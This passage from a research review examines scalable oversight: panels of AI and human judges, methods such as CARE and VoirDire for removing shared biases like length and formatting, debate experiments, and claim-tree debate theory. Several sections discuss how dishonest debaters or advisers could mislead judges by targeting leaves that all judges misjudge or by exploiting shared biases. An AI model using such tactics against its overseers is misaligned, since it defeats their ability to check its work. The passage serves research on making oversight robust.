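CARE is meant to separate quality from shared taste using only the judges' scores. It assumes that a hidden quality and several hidden nuisance factors, such as length, affect many judges' scores at once. It first estimates which pairs of judges have scores that are still related after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It then splits these relationships into links between particular judges and patterns shared across the whole panel. It treats the strongest shared pattern as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

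Zhao and colleagues tested this method with panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. The method had the lowest error on every dataset with numerical scores, up to 26.8% lower than a majority vote. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, one of its two versions was the most accurate on five of six datasets. The method also cut the acceptance rate for the "Thought process:" response from 67% to zero, but it still accepted the word "Solution" 37% of the time.

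The choice of version matters. On one dataset of preferences between online replies, one version of CARE scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a plain majority vote scored 62.6%. A deeper problem is that CARE treats the strongest pattern as quality. If all the judges' scores depend more on length than on quality, CARE will treat length as quality and amplify that bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard when this is a risk.

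*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), from the same research group, proves that scores alone can't, in general, distinguish quality from nuisance factors. In a simple model with one quality factor and one nuisance factor, different mixtures of the two produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so collecting more scores wouldn't reveal which pattern is quality. Shin and Sala therefore change the nuisance factor deliberately and observe how the judges respond.

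The method starts by rewriting an answer in ways that should not change its quality. When judges rate a restaurant review, for example, one rewrite makes the text more concise and another wraps it in formatting tags. When judges compare two answers, a rewrite may swap their order. Automatic checks reject rewrites that, for example, change a number or drop a negation. The same judges score both versions, and the method records how much each judge's score changed, usually for 32 pairs of each kind of rewrite.

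Subtracting one judge's score from a multiple of another's can remove a shared bias that averaging leaves in place, provided the judges have the bias to different degrees and someone has measured it. Suppose a longer answer, no better than the original, gains two points from judge A and one from judge B. Their average rises by 1.5 points, and adding more judges with the same bias would not remove this error. Twice B's score minus A's stays the same, because the two points cancel. If an answer really improves and each judge gives it one more point, the same combination also rises by one point.

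Subtraction also magnifies random noise. If A and B have independent random errors of equal size, the variance of twice B minus A is ten times that of their average. VoirDire has to balance the two problems, and does so in two steps. It first collects the measured movements in a matrix, G, whose entry for two judges is the average product of their movements. An entry is large and positive when the same rewrites push both judges far in the same direction. The method then reduces the part of the scores that lies along the most sensitive directions:

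x′ = x − α G x / λ

Here x is the list of the judges' scores for one answer, λ is the largest eigenvalue of G (the strength of its most sensitive direction), and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 removes the most sensitive direction entirely, and setting it to 0 leaves the scores unchanged.

In the second step, the method chooses the judges' weights, w, to make this ratio as large as possible:

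variance of w·x′ across answers / (w·Gw + ρ|w|²)

The numerator favours weights that still separate the answers. In the denominator, w·Gw penalises weights that respond to the rewrites, and ρ|w|² penalises extreme weights, which magnify noise. The final score is the weighted sum, and some judges can receive negative weights, as A did in the example.

Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets, and on 11 of them it was more accurate than every other method they tried, including CARE. The exception was detecting toxic comments, where CARE scored 74.7% and VoirDire 73.9%. On preference and yes-or-no tasks, VoirDire's largest lead over the strongest competitor was 5.3 points. In a separate test, they added heavy formatting to answers that judges had scored out of ten. The plain average of the scores changed by 0.51 points and VoirDire's score by 0.30, so VoirDire reduced the bias from formatting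 but did not eliminate it.

### Why a larger panel helped in VoirDire

Shin and Sala also varied the number of judges. VoirDire was 5.5 to 10 points more accurate with 20 judges than with two on all six preference and yes-or-no datasets. For numerical scores, going from two judges to 11 reduced the average error on five of six datasets. On the sixth, where the judges rate research papers out of ten, the average error rose from 1.60 to 1.86 points.

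This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kohli or Laddha and colleagues, because Shin and Sala made a different comparison. They compared 20 judges with two, and don't report how the best of the 20 would have done alone. By Kohli's measure, enlarging a very small panel also helps, though most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. Two judges count as 1.45 effective votes on average, five as 1.96 and nine as 2.18.

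The panels also differed in how varied their judges were. Shin and Sala's 20 judges came from six developers and ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A random pair from this group may contain no good judge, while the full panel always does, and VoirDire can give that judge more weight. The five finalists in the jury experiment were within 1.3 points of one another, so there was little to gain from identifying the best one. Diversity of origin can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli's panel had judges from seven families and was still worth only two independent votes.

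There was also more room to improve on Chatbot Arena, where judges predict which of two AI answers a person preferred. A majority vote of all 20 judges was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while VoirDire reached 64.6% with the same judges. The experiment doesn't rule out that a single strong model could do even better.

The most important difference for panel design is calibration data. VoirDire creates its rewrites without correct answers, but uses correct answers to choose which kinds of rewrite to keep and how strongly to correct the scores. Shin and Sala set aside 10% to 15% of each dataset for this. Kohli's accuracy weighting showed that known answers alone are not enough. It could give an inaccurate judge less weight, but it had no information about what had misled the judge.

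Unequal weights can remove an error that an equal average of two judges would not, as the example of A and B shows. Kohli argues that methods such as CARE face the same limit because no weighting can get a third independent vote out of two, but this goes too far, since the effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average. Removing errors with unequal weights is hard in practice, as the loss on AlphaNLI from correlation-based weights showed, and Kohli tested neither CARE nor VoirDire. Shin and Sala did not test whether their method, applied to a panel of strong judges, beats the panel's best member. That would be the most useful experiment for deciding between the two views.

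### Asking one model several times

The cheapest way to form a panel of judges is to call the same model several times. This can correct errors that vary between calls, such as when a judge overlooks a step in one reading and catches it in another. It can't correct a verdict that the judge gets wrong in most runs, as Peng and colleagues' nine-run experiment showed.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, does little to make judges more independent. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to temperature and prompts failed to restore variety to a single model's output. In Kohli's panel, using a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0 left the effective number of votes at 2.17, and rewording the prompt had just as little effect. These figures measure independence between different models, but they suggest that the shared errors don't depend on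 a particular run or wording. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly more alike, at 1.94 effective votes, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Repeated calls to one judge are more useful if each call changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers. All nine of Kohli's judges retained some preference for whichever RewardBench answer came first. Calls that keep the same order would repeat that preference, but if half the calls swap the order, the preference helps each answer equally often and largely cancels. This applies VoirDire's idea to one judge and one known bias.

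### From single answers to debates

All these judges evaluated one finished text, or two side by side, with no opponent to point out flaws. The figure of two effective votes therefore doesn't transfer to debate. An opponent who exposes a trick could correct every judge who would have fallen for it, removing the errors they share. But a persuasive debater could also mislead judges who would otherwise have disagreed. Kohli's result for step-by-step reasoning is weak evidence of this risk, since a debate transcript gives every judge the same reasoning to follow. The jury experiment is further from debate than the others, because its judges could see the correct answer.

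The method for measuring independence does transfer to debate. A developer can run debates on questions with known answers, record which judges err on which debates, and calculate the effective number of votes before paying for a larger panel. The same debates would show whether the panel is more accurate than its best member.

The shared preference for length, formatting and citations probably carries over to debate as well, since a debater can supply all of them. VoirDire's approach could be adapted to test for it by swapping the order of the speakers, shortening one side's turns without removing any claims, or stripping out the formatting, and then checking which judges change their verdicts. Evasion and the double meaning of "the iceberg" in OpenAI's debates would be much harder to correct for, because they are part of the argument and removing them would change what the judge is supposed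 to evaluate.

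## Do several judges beat one when they read a debate?

Most of the evidence on panels of debate judges comes from one study, which Carro and colleagues published in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific developments that few people know well, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the change in accuracy measures the debate's effect.

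In the human part of the study, 507 people each judged one exchange. About half started with the correct general belief about their topic and half with the mistaken one.

| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
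| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Among the 92 people who read a debate alone, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it depends on the 23 people who changed their minds. People who questioned a single adviser became no more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The two conditions started ten points apart, and chance could explain the difference between their final accuracies.

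### Seventy-two groups of three

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the verdicts each person had already given alone as votes. The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups before the debate and in 45 afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 33 and 47.

Both gains are statistically significant, but they measure the effect of reading the debate. Testing whether several judges beat one requires comparing the groups with single judges who also read it. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) answered correctly after reading the debate. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved.

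With only 72 groups, though, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is consistent both with fully independent judges and with judges so alike that voting gains nothing. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points would require about 2,100 single verdicts and as many group verdicts.

The accuracy of the groups depended heavily on what most members believed at the start. When the majority started with the correct belief, groups were right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 70% for single judges who started with it. When the majority started with the mistaken belief, groups were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for single judges who started with it. These figures are rough because there were only 36 groups of each kind, but they fit Condorcet's theorem, which predicts that majority voting helps when judges are right more than half the time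 and hurts when they are right less than half the time.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people met in chat rooms of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Before the discussion 80 were right, and afterwards 79 were, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the hybrid sessions, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The number of people who were right rose from 57 to 60 out of 105, which could easily be chance.

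### Panels made of one model

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each changed by about three points or less. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

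The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues had to create mistaken judges. They instructed each judge to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They then built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in which one belief was held by one more judge than the other.

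| Judges | Correct belief in the majority | Mistaken belief in the majority | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.4% | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| Three, majority vote | 95.5% | 12.1% | 53.8% |
| Seven, majority vote | 91.9% | 20.7% | 56.3% |

The difference between three and seven judges is not statistically significant, and the design made it unlikely that a larger panel would help. Copies given the same belief ran at temperature 0, so they were probably close to duplicates, and the majority's belief largely decided the verdict. The experiment shows that debate followed by a vote rarely produces the right verdict when most of the panel starts out wrong. It is much weaker evidence about judges who make mistakes independently.

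This appears to be the only published experiment that varies how many judges read the same debate, and it compares just two panel sizes. Every group of human voters had three members. Carro and colleagues didn't test a plain vote among different AI models, which a developer would probably try first.

Discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that drew their members from five models and gave each a demographic persona. In panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% with discussion. When three copies had to reach a consensus, it fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

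The difference seems to arise because outnumbered copies mostly conformed to the majority, while different models sometimes persuaded one another. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

The mixed panels' members were already right 61.3% of the time before they read the debate, so debate and discussion together added only three points. The panels also beat the best single judge under similar instructions, GPT-4o at 60.9%, by about three points, but nobody tested whether that lead was more than chance. It is also unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

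The small open models tended to favor whichever argument came first. When the judges weren't instructed to hold a belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time if the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% if it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Reversing the order for half the panel would help Llama, which averages 63% across the two orders, but not Gemma, which averages below 50%.

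### Do people make the same mistakes?

The best evidence on whether people err on the same questions comes from a study of people checking an AI's answers, not from debate. For *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, saw which answer GPT-4 gave and why, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

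Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted its answers would have done as well. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it.

Accuracy varied much more between questions than between people. Recchia and colleagues measured accuracy in log odds, the logarithm of the odds a participant gave to the correct answer, and found a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. If a typical participant gives the correct answer a 75% chance on an average question, they would give it 56% on a question one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation weaker would give it 69% on the average question.

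This suggests that a second judge from the same pool will often struggle with the same questions as the first. We can't calculate an error correlation from the figures, because they leave out variation that comes from neither the person nor the question. The same wrong answers from GPT-4 were also an obvious influence on all the participants. In a debate, an opponent would have attacked those answers.

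Recchia and colleagues' other two analyses suggest how shared errors arise. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time when they only chatted with the model and 73% when they also saw a short argument for each answer, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which teams of people and AI models had outperformed either alone on factual questions. People who ended up with the right answer averaged 4.5 turns per conversation with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong.

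Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can produce good results, but it defeats the purpose of a panel, because judges who follow it all vote for the model's answer when none of them knows the answer.

### What a mixed panel can gain

Panels can also include people with different starting beliefs, but findings differ on which of them debate helps most. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2 points, while sceptical judges gained 4.7. They assessed claims about COVID-19 from the AI systems' arguments, without seeing any sources. The study also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

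Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Single judges who started with the mistaken belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those who started with the correct one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the mistaken judges had more room to improve. The topics probably mattered too, because Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people hold weak beliefs, whereas most people had spent years forming opinions about the pandemic.

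Suppose that after a debate, judges who started with the correct belief are right 70% of the time and judges who started with the mistaken one are right 44% of the time, about the rates in Carro and colleagues' experiments. If their votes are independent, a panel of three is right 78% of the time when all three started with the correct belief, 67% when one started with the mistaken belief, 54% when two did and 41% when all three did.

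A developer who doesn't know which belief is correct can't tell which of these panels is best. Three judges from the same side will be right either 78% or 41% of the time, or about 60% on average. Two judges from one side and one from the other will be right either 67% or 54% of the time, or about 61% on average. Mixing a three-judge panel therefore hardly changes its average accuracy, but it raises the worst case from 41% to 54%.

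Mixing matters more in a large panel. If half the judges come from each side, their average accuracy is 57%, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. A large panel from one side becomes almost certain to be right or wrong, depending on the side. But the benefit of mixing depends on debate moving the mistaken judges far enough. If they were right only 25% of the time, as may happen with strongly held beliefs, the average would be 47.5% and a large mixed panel would choose the wrong answer.

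Selecting judges for their mainstream beliefs raises accuracy when the mainstream view is right, but it also removes the dissenting votes that are needed when that view is wrong.

### Judges below the floor

Condorcet's argument for panels requires each judge to be right more than half the time, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls competence. Judges who are less accurate than that need better evidence or a different format, because adding more judges like them won't help. Debate could raise weak judges' accuracy above half, but some judges are too weak to benefit from it.

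In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the point at which debate starts to help. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem in logic, mathematics or programming, and another copy of that model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same company then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

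| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Gain in accuracy over consultancy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
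| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

Debate clearly helped in the first five rows and had no clear effect in the last three. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't fully explain this difference. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained almost 11 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the programming problems and showed no clear gain.

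The accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), ties the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate, where it mostly summarised the arguments once the critic had spoken. Qwen3.5-35B checked almost every time in both formats. The paper covers only five pairings of models and tasks, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show how much each condition matters.

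Passing this threshold is different from being right more than half the time, because a judge can be right well over half the time without learning anything from a debate. A judge that benefits on average can also be right less than half the time on some questions. For example, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the critic was wrong on harder questions. But when several judges follow the critic, counting their votes means counting the critic's opinion several times.

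One reader of the post objected that the format is a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is not adversarial. Their judges never had to resist a debater committed to defending a false answer, so the threshold could be higher in a debate where one side has to mislead the judge to win.

### Asking the advisers to settle it

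*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy for weak judges. Two AI advisers start with different answers and work together to find out which is correct. In each of up to five turns, they identify the premise or step on which they disagree, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither adviser could change sides.

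Judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one adviser had initially answered correctly. The advantage depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself, but they compared weaker and stronger judges with only this pair of advisers.

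Some of the debate judges were far below the accuracy floor. On the hardest set of questions, drawn from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right only 34.7% of the time when it judged debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreement resolution raised its accuracy only to 38.6%. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 34.7% of the time, would be right about 28% of the time, so a panel would do worse than one judge here.

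The method works mainly by having the advisers, rather than the judge, decide the answer. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so adding judges would change almost nothing. The judge's own errors matter less, but when both advisers agree on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it. Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure, but a judge would need to know which adviser was stronger.

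Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. Disagreement resolution is therefore useful when the main problem is a judge's lack of ability, but it offers little protection against advisers that try to mislead the judge into accepting a false answer, which is the case debate was meant to handle.

### Choosing and weighting human judges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on how to get better judgments from people. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists among its open questions whether developers should give more weight to confident answers, and whether they should give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

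Carro and colleagues' results give some support to weighting answers by confidence. Among people who read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 brought accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. When people were put in groups of three, weighting their votes by confidence got two more groups out of 72 right than a plain vote did, too small a difference to show that weighting is better.

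Confidence was a much worse guide for AI judges with an instructed belief. These judges were about 10 points more confident when their answer agreed with that belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when their answer was correct. Judges instructed to hold the mistaken belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so weighting by confidence would give the correct answers less weight. People can have the same problem. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, research made participants more confident in wrong answers.

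Weighting people by their past performance can help only to the extent that some judge better than others. People differed little in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had recruited only freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task. A more varied pool, or one that included experts in surgery or law, would give a developer a wider range of ability to select from.

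UK AISI also asks whether judges should discuss a question before rating it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer judgments. The results from Carro and colleagues' chat rooms are discouraging about discussion, but they cover only one short format, used after everyone had committed to an answer. The 20 minutes of research helped Recchia and colleagues' participants on average, roughly doubling the odds they gave to the correct answer. Most of GPT-4's answers were correct, however, and the research made participants more confident in the incorrect ones. A developer who gives judges more time should therefore measure the effect separately on questions where the AI is wrong.

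## What does a larger claim tree gain, and what does it cost?

A judge who is usually wrong about a whole dispute may still be right about a small piece of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which one debater has written a long program and the other says one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second picks out one step, a call to a library function (ready-made code from elsewhere), and says the library doesn't behave as the first debater claims. The judge then only has to find out what that one call does, and never has to read the program.

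The debaters know the whole tree and can lead the judge to the leaf that matters, so the judge doesn't have to answer the thousands of small questions that splitting creates. Irving and colleagues tried a miniature version of this in 2018, using as the judge an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 74.4% of the time. This rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, partly because the judge then had two digits to choose from instead of ten.

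### What the theorems require of the judge

To see which problems a debate along a single path could solve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater gives it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP. Each further round adds a reply, so in a two-round debate, Alice wins if she can make a statement that the program accepts no matter how Bob replies.

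If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate with the best possible play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes with up to 300 binary digits. The range contains about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, but a debate that halves it each round reaches a single number in 300 rounds.

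Ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work through every possible debate using about as much memory as one transcript. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination removes this limit. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a false claim about a computation whose state is too large to fit in the transcript. The honest debater can question copies of that debater about single digits of the state, and so find the false step or expose a contradiction. Debate with cross-examination can solve any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

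Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake at the leaf. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judge accuracy, only the debaters' ability limits debate. The threshold's value doesn't follow from the theorem, and finding out whether people are above it requires experiments.

The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power is a problem because the honest debater might need exponentially more work to refute an argument than the opponent needed to make it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge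 checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The method works only for arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time.

Doubly-efficient debate also has a version for inconsistent judges. In one example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would say the study has a clear flaw. If the opponent objects, the judge polls raters on that one question. The first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

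The number of judgments in the poll grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the judgments. K is defined so that if the chance of a "yes" moves by at most δ on every question, the chance of a final "yes" moves by less than Kδ. If K stays constant as the argument grows, the poll stays the same size. But if small errors add up over all T steps, K can be as large as T, and polling then takes more judgments than checking every step. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, so the theorem is useful for predicting how the number of judgments grows but not how many a developer would need in practice.

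This model treats the raters' answers as the truth, so a bias that all raters share doesn't count as an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if the judge is wrong on some subset of questions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reading log₂ s + 3 bits is enough for the judge when the computation has s elementary steps. The opponent's pointer to the alleged mistake takes log₂ s bits, and the other three give the claimed result of that step and its two inputs. A computation of about a million steps requires 23 bits, and doubling its length adds one. This result again assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

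### A hundred claims that must all hold

Real judges make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on the number of leaves. Suppose an argument has 100 leaves, all of which must be true, and each judge has an independent 2% chance of misjudging any leaf. If one judge checks every leaf, that judge accepts a sound argument only when all 100 verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

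| Method | Judgments | Sound arguments that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One judge on every leaf | 100 | 13% |
| Three judges on every leaf | 300 | 89% |
| Five judges on every leaf | 500 | 99% |
| Five judges on every leaf, but everyone misjudges one leaf in 200 | 500 | 60% |
| Debate, one judge on the disputed leaf | 1 | 98% |
| Debate, five judges on the disputed leaf | 5 | 99.99% |

A majority of five independent judges misjudges about one leaf in 13,000, which is rare enough for a tree of 100 leaves. Errors the judges share undo most of this improvement. If all the judges misjudge the same one leaf in 200, adding judges cannot raise the survival rate above 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

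Using one judge per leaf keeps out nearly all false arguments. An argument with a single false leaf passes only if the judge misses the flaw and approves the other 99 leaves, which happens about 0.3% of the time. But this method rejects nearly every argument, so a rejection is very weak evidence that an argument is false.

In a debate, the judge decides only the disputed leaf, so the error stays near 2% whether the tree has a hundred leaves or a million. This is true only if the honest debater can find the flaw, which a dishonest opponent can make very difficult.

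The 2% figure also depends on errors being random. When the argument is sound, the dishonest debater chooses which leaf to attack. This choice doesn't help if every leaf has the same 2% risk of being misjudged. But if all judges misjudge the same one leaf in 200, 39% of trees with 100 leaves contain at least one such leaf, and a debater who knows the judges well will attack it. Debate then fails about as often as checking every leaf with five judges, and the risk grows with the size of the tree.

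### Dividing a budget of judgments

The first few judges on a leaf remove most of the random error, so a developer who uses debate would do better to spend the rest of the budget on judging other debates than on adding judges to that leaf.

A developer who checks every leaf has to choose between more judges and smaller leaves. Each row below uses about 500 judgments and gives a sound argument the same 99.2% chance of surviving. The last column shows the highest error rate independent judges can have on each leaf.

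| Leaves | Judges per leaf | Highest error rate per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.0016% |
| 166 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% |
| 55 | 9 | 6.8% |

Splitting each of 100 leaves into five, with one judge each, would improve survival only if it cut the error rate from 2% to less than 0.0016%, which seems unlikely. If the error rate only falls in proportion to leaf size, survival is 93% with 166 leaves, 99.2% with 100 and 99.96% with 55. So when judges err independently, a developer should split claims until judges are right much more often than not, then spend the rest of the budget on more judges per leaf.

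This advice changes when judges make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, so most of the votes in the last row could be wasted. Smaller leaves can still help if splitting cuts the rate of shared errors by a larger factor than it raises the number of leaves. Going from 100 leaves to 200 raises the 61% ceiling only if the share of leaves that all the judges get wrong falls below one in 400.

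The budget also goes further if contested leaves get more votes than easy ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept collecting votes on each step until one answer led by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

Suppose a tree has 100 leaves, judges are right 98% of the time, and each leaf is judged until one verdict leads by three. A sound argument then has a 99.9% chance of survival. This takes about 312 judgments on average, compared with 500 for panels of five, because most leaves get three matching verdicts straight away. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves, s, so the total number of judgments grows in proportion to s log s.

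Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini, called it separately for each move and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The task was a puzzle, not a debate, and the prompt contained the strategy for solving it, so each step was mechanical. Even so, some errors clustered on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on more steps than that, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out very long or badly formatted answers reduced the clustering. Judges of ordinary arguments would probably share more errors, as the panels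 of AI judges did.

### Errors at the joints

A judge may also have to check whether the parts of an argument imply the whole. A tree with 100 leaves that splits every claim in two has 99 of these inferences. If one judge with a 2% error rate checks each leaf and each inference, only 1.8% of sound arguments pass all 199 checks. Splitting every claim into ten leaves only 11 inferences, and 11% of sound arguments pass at the same error rate. But a judge must then decide whether ten claims together establish another, which is probably harder.

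Debate can avoid most of this drawback. The rules Barnes and colleagues used in 2019 let debaters object to an argument's overall structure as well as to particular claims. The next round could therefore be about a faulty joint, and the judge still had only one dispute to decide. If the judge instead has to approve every joint on the way down, a path through the two-way tree can require eight judgments, seven on joints and one on a leaf. One judge with a 2% error rate gets all eight right 85% of the time.

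How hard a joint is for the judge depends on how the parts combine. In the prime-counting debate, the judge only has to add. Irving and colleagues note that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not give the right result in general.

Irving and colleagues also describe a judge following an argument about unfamiliar mathematics. Both debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique. The judge can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. There is good reason for the unease, because left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, and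 this judge would not know to look for that qualification.

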